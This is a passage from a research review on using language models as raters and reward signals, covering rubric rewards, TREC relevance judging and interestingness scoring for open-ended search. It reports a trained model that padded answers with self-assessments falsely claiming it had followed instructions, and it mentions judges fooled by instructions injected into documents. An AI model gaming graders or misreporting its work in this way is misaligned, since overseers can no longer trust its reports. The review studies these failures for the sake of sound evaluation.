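The rubrics are a plausible cause, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be padded or wrong. No people judged the trained models here either. The three stronger models agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that people would share those models' overall preferences.

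In another case, a simple program could confirm the damage. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) examined a model trained with an earlier rubric reward, Rubric-ARM, on 541 prompts that included checkable instructions. The model ended 133 responses with a summary or an assessment of its own work, up from 10 before training, and in 56 of the 133 it claimed to have followed the instructions. It broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters. Accuracy recovered by 12 points when the check ignored the first line, the last line and bold type, so many of the failures came from text the model had added around its answer. Models trained with the paper's own method, which lets the grader use tools, rarely behaved this way.

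Training with rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded a small model's answers against criteria curated by experts. On 81 test prompts, the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30, while the answers became a third shorter. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined, so stopping the training early would have been sensible. A second language model, GPT-5.4-mini, checked the trained model.

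A better way of combining verdicts into a reward may also help. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat each verdict as evidence about an answer's overall quality, much as an exam board estimates a pupil's ability from which questions the pupil got right. This raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard training method, but the score measures how well answers meet rubric criteria and isn't a human judgement.

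### What experts thought of the trained model

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest human evidence on rubric rewards in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Other models extracted research goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original model graded the plans. For 100 goals, twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans the model wrote before and after training. Three of the experts worked on each goal for up to 45 minutes each, or 225 hours in all.

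| Question | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements better | 77.1% |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts' average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This modest improvement shows that training a model on another model's ratings can lead it to do work that experts prefer. The trained model's plans covered more but were less simple, similar to the pattern that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Here, though, people still preferred the trained model overall, possibly because Goel and colleagues penalised plans longer than 750 words after plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

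The loss of feasibility probably came from the grader. During training, the plans' ratings for efficiency in cost and effort rose when the frozen Qwen3 model graded them but fell when Claude 4 Sonnet did. Claude is a stronger model that had helped to select the training examples but didn't supply the rewards. The experts' answers agree with Claude's. Claude's overall scores also stopped keeping pace with the grader's after about 120 training steps, so the researchers used the version from step 100. A stronger model can therefore catch some of a grader's mistakes during training, when asking experts at every step would cost too much. It couldn't have replaced the experts at the end, because even the majority verdict of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (κ = 0.297).

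## Ratings of relevance in search

To compare search systems, researchers run them on the same queries over the same collection of documents. People label the systems' highest-ranked documents for relevance, and researchers use the labels to compute a score for each system.

The simplest score, precision at 10, is the share of a system's first ten documents that are relevant. Another common one, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives more credit for relevant documents near the top:

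nDCG = (sum of label / log₂(position + 1)) / (the same sum for the best possible order)

Suppose people label the relevance of a query's three documents, A, B and C, as 2, 0 and 1. A system that ranks them in that order gets 2/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 = 2.5. The best order, A, C, B, would get 2.63, so the system's nDCG is 2.5 / 2.63 = 0.95. Its final score is its average nDCG over all the queries.

### Starting from the searcher

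The person who searched is the best judge of which documents are useful. The person who wrote the TREC query "hubble telescope achievements" wanted scientific achievements, so pages that covered only the telescope's faults and repairs didn't count. Another reader couldn't have known that from the query alone, which is why TREC had each person who wrote a query in the same collection label the documents for it.

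At Bing, Thomas and colleagues collected labels from employees, contractors and members of the public, who marked results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad. This produced about 2.5 million pairs with a known preference, in about ten languages. The researchers used such labels to choose a model and a prompt. Compared with typical crowd workers, Bing's best crowd workers were 19% more accurate, its employees 24% and GPT-4 28%. When Bing retrained parts of its search engine on GPT-4's labels and changed nothing else, relevance improved by about as much as it normally would in six months.

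These searchers had described what they were looking for. Thomas and colleagues expect model labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which come without a description. In July 2026, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues reported that model judgements can diverge from users' preferences when a query is ambiguous. Their method gives the model a short summary of how earlier users responded to similar queries and results.

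### GPT-4 against TREC's assessors

Bing's data are private, but Thomas and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a public TREC collection from 2004. They took 3,000 query-document pairs, split equally between those that assessors had labelled highly relevant, relevant and not relevant, and merged the top two labels for the comparison. They also tested 32 versions of the prompt by including or leaving out each of five parts.

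| Part of the prompt | Average change in κ |
|---|---|
| Rate topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score | +0.21 |
| Explanation of which documents should count | +0.06 |
| Fuller statement of the query | +0.01 |
| "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| Simulate five raters | −0.13 |

Agreement with the assessors ranged from a κ of 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the version. Earlier researchers had people relabel documents from the same collection and measured a κ of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers and 0.58 for people in a controlled lab.

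Thomas and colleagues then rewrote the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They could not predict from the wording which versions would do well, but they could identify them using human labels. They split the 3,000 pairs in half 1,000 times, each time picking the best paraphrase on one half. In 989 of the splits, that paraphrase beat the original prompt on the other half.

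When GPT-4 rated a document relevant, the assessors agreed 94% of the time. That figure depends on the sample, in which two thirds of the documents were relevant. Only about 6% of the full collection of 311,000 labelled documents were. If GPT-4 made errors at the same rates on the full collection, it would rate about 43,000 documents relevant, compared with the assessors' 17,000, and the assessors would agree on only about a third of those 43,000. Testing a model on a sample with a much higher share of relevant documents than the collection can therefore make it look much more reliable than it would be in use.

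The systems still ranked in a similar order when GPT-4's labels replaced the human ones. GPT-4 relabeled the documents returned by 110 runs, where a run is one system's results for all the queries. Kendall's tau between the human and model rankings was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the score used to rank the runs, and the top three runs were always the same.

### The case for replacing people

Faggioli and colleagues had already found a tau of 0.86 in 2023, when they used GPT-3.5 to relabel results from a 2021 TREC task. They still argued against replacing human raters, partly because search engines exist to serve people and partly because of circularity.

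Microsoft hadn't released its software, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, published an open-source reproduction. A larger team, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), then tested UMBRELA at TREC 2024, on a task where systems find passages for a language model to use in its answers. The queries were new, so the model couldn't have seen the labels in training. The ranking of systems by UMBRELA's labels matched the ranking by human labels with a tau of 0.89, but when systems were ranked on each query separately, the average tau was only 0.55.

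The team also tried two ways of combining people with the model. In one, UMBRELA discarded some passages and people labelled the rest. In the other, people revised UMBRELA's labels. Neither brought the ranking of systems closer to the fully human one. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human labels for comparing systems, although one of them, Soboroff, had argued against model relevance judgements in the same year.

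Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones, which raises the overall tau. Researchers who propose a new method usually need to show that it beats the best existing systems. Among the top 20 of the 75 systems, tau was only 0.51, so human and model labels ranked 24% of pairs in opposite orders. The system ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels was 28th by human labels.

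The 2024 data can't show whether UMBRELA was worse than a second group of people would have been, because people labelled passages for only 27 queries and no second group labelled them again. Any two sets of labels tend to agree less about systems that are close together, so human assessors might also have disagreed about many of the top 20.

The following year's results were similar. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with the combined labels of several newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The queries were two or three sentences long, and labels ran from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of the request a passage answered. Tau, calculated from the published nDCG scores, was about 0.92 for all 46 runs, 0.81 for the top 20 and 0.51 for the top 10. Clarke and Dietz had found 0.56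 for the top 15 of 75 runs, which is about the same share as the top 10 of 46. So there is no sign that newer models had become better at ranking the top runs.

Agreement on single passages was much lower. In a separate labelling task, the best of the 36 sets of labels that teams submitted exactly matched the human labels 34% of the time (κ = 0.21). The task used a five-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, so this κ isn't comparable with the 0.64 that Thomas and colleagues found with only two possible labels. One entry in NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) took the majority verdict of several UMBRELA variants, but matched only 27% of the human labels (κ = 0.18).

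### Why errors cancel, except between close rivals

A ranking of search systems can be accurate even when many labels are wrong, because each system's score averages over many passages and queries. If the errors are unrelated to the systems, some raise a score and others lower it. Systems also return many of the same passages, and an error on a shared passage affects the score of every system that returned it.

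Suppose label errors typically shift the gap between two systems by 0.1 on each query, in a random direction. Over 27 queries, the average gap typically shifts by 0.1 / √27, or about 0.02. The table gives the chance that such errors put the worse system ahead.

| True gap between the systems | 27 queries | 301 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.03 | 6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 4% |

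At TREC 2025, the best and worst runs were 0.43 apart when scored with human labels, while the first and tenth were only 0.07 apart. With gaps this uneven, a labelling method can rank most pairs of runs correctly and still fail to identify the best run.

If the model's labels consistently favour one system by 0.02, that system will outscore a rival that is really 0.01 better, no matter how many queries are used. The most obvious candidates for this advantage are systems that rank their results with a similar model.

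### When systems rank with the judge

In many search systems, a fast program finds candidate documents and a slower one, called a re-ranker, puts them in a better order. A relevance judge also scores documents, so it can serve as a re-ranker. Soboroff's objection was based on this. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) explores the opposite, using re-rankers to supply the labels.

The run that came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels was a deliberate demonstration by Clarke's team. The team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, then had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. Another of the team's runs used a language model to re-rank the organisers' baseline results, which moved the baseline from ninth to fourth by human labels and from seventh to third by UMBRELA's. Re-ranking with a model can therefore improve a search system, so developers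 have good reason to do it even if they don't want to game the test.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this by re-ranking every system's results using UMBRELA's labels. They scored the new rankings with both human and UMBRELA labels.

| Systems compared | Tau, as submitted | Tau, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
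| Top 10 | | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | | −0.40 |

Re-ranking consistently improved the systems' scores under human labels, but it raised their scores under UMBRELA's labels far more. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

The three documents from the earlier example show how this happens. People gave A, B and C the labels 2, 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives them 1, 2 and 0. Re-ranking by the model's labels gives the order B, A, C, which has an nDCG of 1 by the model's labels but 0.67 by the human labels. Once a system has sorted its results by the judge's labels, scoring it with those labels can penalise it only for documents it failed to find, not for the order of its results.

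The negative tau among the top five is the most striking result but the weakest evidence, because five systems make only ten pairs and a random order would produce a tau of −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there existed before the re-ranking. Re-ranking also made the systems more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to tell apart. The inflated scores and the fall in tau from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 are better evidence of harm.

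The simulation is also close to a worst case, because every system used the same labels that later scored it. A real entrant would have to guess the judge's model and prompt. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came close to doing this. The official retrieval scores for TREC 2026 counted a document as relevant if UMBRELA graded it 2 or higher. The team ran UMBRELA's prompt on two small models, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B, and kept a document if either model graded it 2 or higher. Only 45.5% of the documents they submitted counted as relevant in the official scoring, so using the same prompt with different models evidently reproduced the judge's grades only roughly.

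A judge may still favour systems that use related models. Irankhah and colleagues had GPT-5.6 reorder their system's top results and measured the effect with three sets of model labels. nDCG for the first ten documents rose from 0.574 to 0.627 with GPT-5.5's labels, but fell from 0.635 to 0.620 with labels from Qwen3.5 9B, which had strongly influenced the original order. With only 22 queries, these changes could be due to chance, but Clarke and Dietz cite a larger experiment by Balog and colleagues that found a clear bias towards rankers based on language models.

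### Overrating

Models often call too many documents relevant, a tendency that *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) calls overrating. UMBRELA was more lenient than NIST's assessors at TREC 2024. Some models are also more lenient than others. In Irankhah and colleagues' tests, Ministral 3 14B graded 75.9% of documents 2 or higher, compared with 49.4% for GPT-5.5. A cut-off that works for one model may therefore be far too low for another.

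Overrating can change how systems rank, because it often raises some systems' scores more than others. At TREC 2025, human assessors and GPT-OSS 120B judged whether the passages that systems cited supported their answers. The model gave almost every system a higher score than the assessors did. One system's score rose from 0.41 to 0.68 and another's from 0.49 to 0.57, which reversed their order.

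Website owners can also exploit a language model that rates leniently. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Alaofi and colleagues, who got language models to label irrelevant text as relevant by inserting instructions into it.

Overrating matters most when relevant documents are scarce. Suppose one system finds two relevant documents in its first ten results and another finds one. A model that labels every relevant document correctly, but also labels 20% of the irrelevant ones as relevant, will on average count 3.6 relevant documents for the first system and 2.8 for the second. Across the two systems, more than half of the documents it counts are irrelevant, and on a single query, chance could easily reverse the systems' order.

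This may explain a result from *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested model labels on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese. The labels were too positive, but they ranked systems well by nDCG and by mean reciprocal rank, which depends only on the position of the first relevant document. They ranked systems poorly by precision at 10 and by recall at 10, the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first ten. Asking the model for a rationale made the rankings more accurate but didn't reduce the overrating.

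Precision at 10 is sometimes a reasonable choice. On the 2004 TREC collection, it gave a tau of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for average precision, a score that takes the order of the results into account. Researchers should therefore test model labels with the score they plan to report.

### Other languages and other judges

Most of the published tests use English. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), research on Portuguese collections has found much the same pattern as in English, with models and people often disagreeing about single documents but ranking systems similarly on most scores. Bing's labels covered about ten languages, but Thomas and colleagues didn't report the accuracy for each.

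Models have also judged whether images and captions match. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 82.6% of captions (κ = 0.65). The researchers considered o3 close to an extra annotator but not interchangeable with one, and kept the human labels as their reference.

*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) found that describing the searcher's need more precisely can improve model labels. This is consistent with the gain Thomas and colleagues got from explaining which documents should count as relevant.

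Another approach is to train a separate classifier for each topic. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that these classifiers judged relevance better than prompted language models did. Each classifier needs labels for its own topic, so if people provide them, it can extend their judgements to more documents but can't fully replace them. This makes it most useful when assessors have labelled part of a pool and a new system returns documents they haven't seen.

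### A joint test

Upadhyay and colleagues' overview of TREC 2025 again describes automatic labels as a reliable substitute for human ones when comparing whole systems, but it doesn't discuss circularity. Critics and supporters of model labels are now testing the question together. In *TREC Auto-Judge*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues proposed a contest between model judges, with Clarke as an adviser. Ronak Pradeep, one of UMBRELA's developers, was to be the link to the TREC task that uses UMBRELA. Pradeep also co-authored *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for developing model judges.

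In TREC Auto-Judge, entrants receive the systems' results before the human labels exist and predict how the systems will rank. The organisers then compare each prediction with the human ranking, both across all systems and among the top systems alone. They also plan to measure circularity and how easily the judges are fooled by manipulated documents. Entries for 2026 closed on October 14, and the comparison with human labels is scheduled for after the TREC 2026 conference.

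## Ratings of interestingness and creativity

In an open-ended search, a system keeps generating tasks, ideas or conjectures and builds on the ones it keeps. People can judge a search engine's results against what the searcher wanted, but an open-ended search has no such target, so the system needs some other way to choose what to pursue.

Most of the possibilities are trivial variations, and simple measures of novelty tend to give these high scores. Researchers have therefore used language models instead, because they learn from text in which people describe what interests and bores them.

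### How OMNI chooses what to practise

Zhang and colleagues gave OMNI two filters. The first is learning progress, which measures how quickly the agent's success rate on a task is changing. The program keeps two running averages of the success rate, p₁ and p₂, where p₂ reacts more slowly. It then calculates

learning progress = |f(p₁) − f(p₂)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. If p₂ is 10% and p₁ is 20%, learning progress is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. If p₂ is 80% and p₁ is 90%, learning progress is only about 0.015. The agent therefore mostly practises tasks it has just begun to master. It also practises tasks it has begun to forget, because a fall in success rate counts as well as a rise.

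The second filter is a language model, which was GPT-3 in the main experiment. The program marks the task with the highest success rate as interesting and prompts GPT-3 to identify which of the others are boring for an agent that can already do it. The program then does the same with the unlabelled task that has the highest success rate, until every task has a label. If the agent is best at collecting wood, for example, GPT-3 labels collecting 2 to 10 pieces of wood as boring, and the next interesting task might be placing a table. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 when it chooses what the agent will practise.

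Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The test had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent always failed. If learning progress were the same on all the interesting and boring tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of the practice without the second filter and 0.6% with it. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time.

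| Basis for choosing tasks | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's labels | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Although OMNI's agent rarely practised the boring tasks, it learned more of them too, probably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs little extra skill to collect two. The gain therefore appears even when all tasks are counted equally. GPT-3 affected only which tasks the agent practised, and the reward still came from completing them. Motif, by contrast, rewarded its agent for events that the language model preferred.

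In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues got equally good results when they replaced GPT-3 with a simpler program that grouped tasks by how similar their descriptions were and treated any task in a familiar group as boring. GPT-3 did better only when the researchers added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The description of a compound task looks new, but an agent that can already do both parts gains little by practising them together. So a language model is most useful when it takes some reasoning to see that a variation is trivial.

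### Who decided what was interesting

The researchers chose the 15 interesting tasks themselves and created the boring ones by adding numbers to them, as in "collect 2 wood". They also gave GPT-3 three worked examples, which labelled repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. GPT-3 only had to apply that rule, which is much easier than predicting what people would find interesting. The agents did about as well with GPT-3's labels as with those of an "oracle", but the oracle was the researchers' own list, and nobody else rated the tasks.

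The labels were clearly useful for training, but that doesn't mean they matched human ratings. An accurate estimate of human interest can be a poor guide to what a machine should learn next, as another of the paper's experiments shows. The researchers repeated tasks under other names, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 labelled them boring, as most people probably would. But the agent knew no English and had to learn each phrase separately, so it needed the practice. It learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. When the researchers explained the agent's limitation in the prompt, the number rose to 393.

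Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list of tasks. Their system has a language model propose a task and write the code for it, then compare the task with similar earlier ones and discard it if it isn't interesting enough. In a user study, fifty people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, not whether the tasks were interesting. They agreed with the program that checks for success 72.7% of the time.

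The main measure of progress in that paper counts tasks that the agent can learn and that a language model labels interesting. This is circular, because the system also uses a language model to select interesting tasks. Another measure, which doesn't depend on those labels, places similar tasks close together on a map and counts how much of the map the system covers. Coverage fell significantly when Faldor and colleagues removed the requests and checks for interestingness. That is better evidence that the model's judgements had an effect, but a system can produce varied tasks that people would find dull.

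### Comparisons with ordinary raters

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 crowd workers with some college mathematics rate problems from American school competitions, and hand-written variants of them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Twelve models rated the same 18 problems. The correlation between each model's average ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. The averages of two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.85, so the best models matched the human averages as closely as the data could show. However, 18 problems are very few, and they included "What is 28 + 13?" as a deliberately dull control, which may have raised the correlations.

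The models may also have reached ratings similar to people's for different reasons. Ratings of interest and difficulty shared 47% of their variation for a typical person, but about 90% or more for the reasoning models. These models therefore rated interest almost the same way they rated difficulty, and would probably underrate an easy problem with a charming trick.

The models matched the spread of the human ratings less well than the averages. GPT-5's ratings of a problem would have to move by an average of 21 points to match the human ones. The same distance between the two halves of the human raters was 9.5 points. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, came closest of the single models, at 12 points. Combining the ratings of three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3 reduced the distance to 9 points.

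High agreement can also mean very little when nearly every item gets the same label. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compared GPT-4o with crowd workers on 1,000 photographs from Flickr and reported that nearly all the photographs received the label "interesting", so a program that always answered "interesting" would have agreed with people most of the time.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares models' judgements of stories with votes on Reddit, where people post stories in response to a prompt. In each of its 2,480 pairs of stories, the winner had clearly more votes despite being posted later. The researchers also balanced the pairs for length, because longer stories had won 65% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf model they tested, picked the winner in 73% of pairs, while several small models scored only 56% to 60%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama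 model trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Accuracy was lower, at 72%, when another model was trained to explain its choice before giving it.

A weighted sum of recognisable qualities, such as introspection and shifts of tone, predicted the winner 61% of the time. A story's popularity on Reddit is therefore somewhat related to how it is written, but the votes reflect what readers there enjoyed, which may differ from what a literary editor would choose.

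Psychologists often measure creativity by asking for unusual uses of a common object. Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, had four models suggest 300 uses for objects such as forks and paperclips, then rate the suggestions. The models' ratings correlated with each other at more than 0.7 on average, and the models didn't favour their own suggestions. The ratings also correlated at above 0.77 with the answers treated as correct, but those came from the researchers' assumptions, not from human ratings. The researchers assumed that suggestions were least creative when they had asked the model for common uses, and most creative when they had demanded several rounds of improvement with messages such as "This is your last chance."

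The results therefore show that models can distinguish "Removing earwax from ears" from "Soundproofing model train wheels" as uses for a cotton swab, but not what creativity ratings people would give either one. Al Rabeyah and colleagues cite other research in which model scores on this kind of test correlated strongly with human scores.

### When a model writes the items

An open-ended search has to rate items it has generated itself, and models do much worse on these than on human-written items. Mishra and colleagues asked three models to write interesting competition problems, removed the invalid ones and showed the rest to new crowd workers, who didn't know that a model had written them. The workers gave the problems average ratings of about 60 out of 100. The highest correlation between any model's ratings and the human ratings was only 0.34, which could be due to chance. The models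 that had done best on human-written problems did no better than the others.

Stories show the same pattern. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their trained Llama model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers who compared the two preferred the one the model had picked as best 56.4% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 78%, because one worker's choice is noisier than a total of many votes, and crowd workers may have different tastes from Reddit users. Even so, the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart.

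One likely reason is that generated items differ from the ones people write. When Mishra and colleagues mapped problems by similarity, model-written and human-written problems mostly formed separate clusters. Generated items may also vary less in quality, which makes them harder to rank. A good score on human-written items is therefore not enough to show that a model can rate generated ones. Anyone building a system that selects its own ideas should collect human ratings of that system's output, especially because picking the top-rated item tends to select items the model has overrated.

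### What experts single out

Crowd workers are the wrong target population for choosing conjectures or research ideas. Mathematicians' preferences are unusually easy to study because mathematicians leave records of them. Gangloff studied three kinds of theorem in Mathlib, a library of machine-checked mathematics: those that contributors marked as a file's main results, those on four curated lists, and those that the documentation refers to by name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

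The language model judge, Qwen2.5 32B, rated about 24,000 theorems from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark), given each theorem's statement and proof but not its name. Each theorem's score was the mean of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. The table gives the AUROC for the judge, for Gangloff's weighted features, and for both together.

| Theorems to pick out | Features | Judge | Both |
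|---|---|---|---|
| Main results of a file | 0.748 | 0.761 | 0.790 |
| Results on curated lists | 0.775 | 0.820 | 0.834 |
| Results with a name | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.835 |

The judge was clearly ahead only on the curated lists, and the other two differences could be due to chance. Doing about as well as the features was still impressive, because the judge had no examples of mathematicians' choices to learn from. The most useful features were structural. For instance, mathematicians favoured theorems that rest on a long chain of earlier results, or whose proofs are long compared with their statements. Novelty, measured as distance from the most similar earlier result, barely predicted what mathematicians valued, with an AUROC of at most 0.57 on its own.

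The judge's advantage was similar on every list, including one based on an undergraduate curriculum, and disappeared on named theorems. If the advantage had come from remembering famous statements, it should have been greatest for landmark theorems and extended to named ones. Gangloff concludes that it comes from knowing the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list. Neither a theorem nor its proof contains this information. The judge may have relied on it partly because the prompt was about how central working mathematicians would consider the result.

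The study dates from November 2026, but the two models it used as judges, Qwen and Llama 3.1 70B, are from 2024. Their ratings agreed closely. Models have since become far better at mathematics, so these figures may understate what a current model could do.

An average rating makes sense for this population because its members largely share the same tastes. Using one set of weights for all three kinds of theorem kept 91% to 99% of the above-chance accuracy achieved with separate weights for each kind. Giving algebra, probability and other subfields their own weights didn't improve the predictions.

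An open-ended search most needs to reject trivial variations, which is harder than telling an important theorem from a minor lemma. To test whether a judge could do this, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalisations of 1,467 theorems. With the most trivial variants removed, the judge rated the original highest in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. Using the features instead gave 62%, but mostly because some of them measured how well a statement fitted the preceding text in its file. Authors had written that text to lead up to the original, so a system with a new theorem couldn't use it.

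Evidence on research ideas is similar. Gangloff cites a study by Gu and Krenn in which GPT-4o predicted which ideas experts would rate as interesting, with an AUROC of about 0.67. A model trained on such ratings scored 0.64 but was more accurate at the top of its ranking, which matters more to someone who will read only the 20 top-ranked ideas. Gangloff also cites work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones but slightly less feasible. Selecting for novelty alone would therefore tend to favour ideas that are harder to carry out. Goel and colleagues' training similarly produced research plans that experts found less feasible.

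Experts also disagree about why something is interesting. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much qualities such as a simple and elegant statement mattered to them. For each quality, the answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers when asked 50 times, so they would be a poor guide to how much experts' reasons vary.

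### Past taste and later value

Language models learn from what people have already written, so their ratings may favour whatever resembles past successes. Gangloff tested this by predicting choices that people made later. One test used Mathlib's curated lists from four dates to predict which theorems people would add. The judge's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the features. But most of the additions were classics that mathematicians had long valued, such as Roth's theorem, so the judge was mostly recognising established reputations.

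Another test measured how well the judge could predict which results within a paper later papers would cite, using 4,244 papers from 2010 to 2018. The judge's AUROC was only 0.59, or 0.60 when combined with the features. The authors' own choices predicted citations slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.625 based on whether they put a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or something lesser, such as a lemma. Later value seems hard for anyone to foresee, and the authors had an advantage because many readers see only the introduction. The judge may also have seen some of the citing papers in training, so this wasn't a pure forecast.

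A third test used 1,418 papers posted after the judge's release, so memory can't explain the results. The judge predicted which results the authors would state in the introduction with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.67 on older papers. Feature weights fitted to papers from 2010 to 2018 also worked about as well on the new papers as weights fitted to the new papers themselves. Authors' choices about what to put first have evidently changed little, so a model of past taste can work on new papers of a familiar kind.

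New concepts are much harder to assess. When identifying the definitions that Mathlib's contributors had marked as important, the judge had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. The amount of later use was a better guide (0.68), but it isn't known when a definition is first proposed. The features also didn't improve forecasts of later use once Gangloff accounted for how much a definition was used in July 2024.

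Faldor and colleagues suggest that a model might make good judgements beyond the range of human examples if given a growing record of discoveries, but they leave this for future research. Zhang and colleagues propose collecting new human ratings during the search and retraining the model on them. This would keep the model up to date with people's tastes, though people can also overlook an idea whose value becomes clear only later. Gangloff suggests that the system keep a new definition provisionally, try to state and prove results with it, and then judge it by how useful it was.

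## What happens when systems are optimised against the ratings

Researchers usually test a model's ratings on ordinary items, such as typical search results or published stories. A system that optimises against the ratings looks for the items that score highest, and the model has overrated a disproportionate number of these. The ratings can therefore agree closely with human judgements on ordinary items but be badly wrong on the items the system selects.

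### Picking the best of 100

Suppose an item's model rating and its human rating (the average rating people would give it) both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.7. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an item's expected human rating is 0.7 times its model rating. The highest model rating among 100 random items is about 2.5 on average, so the item with that rating has an expected human rating of 0.7 × 2.5, or about 1.8.

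The rating overstates how good the chosen item is, but the item is still far better than average, and a longer search will find better ones. The correlation falls to 0.37 among the tenth of items with the highest ratings and 0.29 among the top hundredth. This is because the ratings of the top items differ less from each other, while the errors are as large as among other items.

This changes when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. As a simple example, suppose one item in 1,000 gets 10 extra points by mistake, whatever its value. The overall correlation falls only from 0.70 to 0.67, and a test on 100 random items would miss every affected item 90% of the time.

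| Number of items searched | Highest rating, normal errors | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

When the ratings contain rare large errors, searching 1,000 items gives a worse result than searching 100, because the top-rated item is usually one that was rated far too high. If the errors also varied widely in size, the top-rated item would be the one with the largest error, and its expected value would approach 0 as the number of items searched grew.

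A random search finds such errors only as often as they occur. Training is more dangerous because it makes a system produce more of whatever was rewarded. A rating error that affects one answer in 1,000 at the start of training can affect nearly all of them by the end.

It also matters which items the model gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when training uses a distorted version of the true value. Suppose one model ranks the worse half of the items correctly but the better half in reverse order, while another ranks the better half correctly and reverses the worse half. If values are spread evenly, both models' ratings correlate at 0.75 with the true value. Yet strong optimisation finds items of middling quality when it uses the first model's ratings, and the best items when it uses the second's. In the paper's calculations, as optimisation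 increased, ratings that ordered only the top 10% correctly soon did almost as well as perfect ratings. The analysis leaves out random errors, but it shows why one overall correlation is a poor guide to how well ratings will work as a reward.

### Early experiments with a stand-in for people

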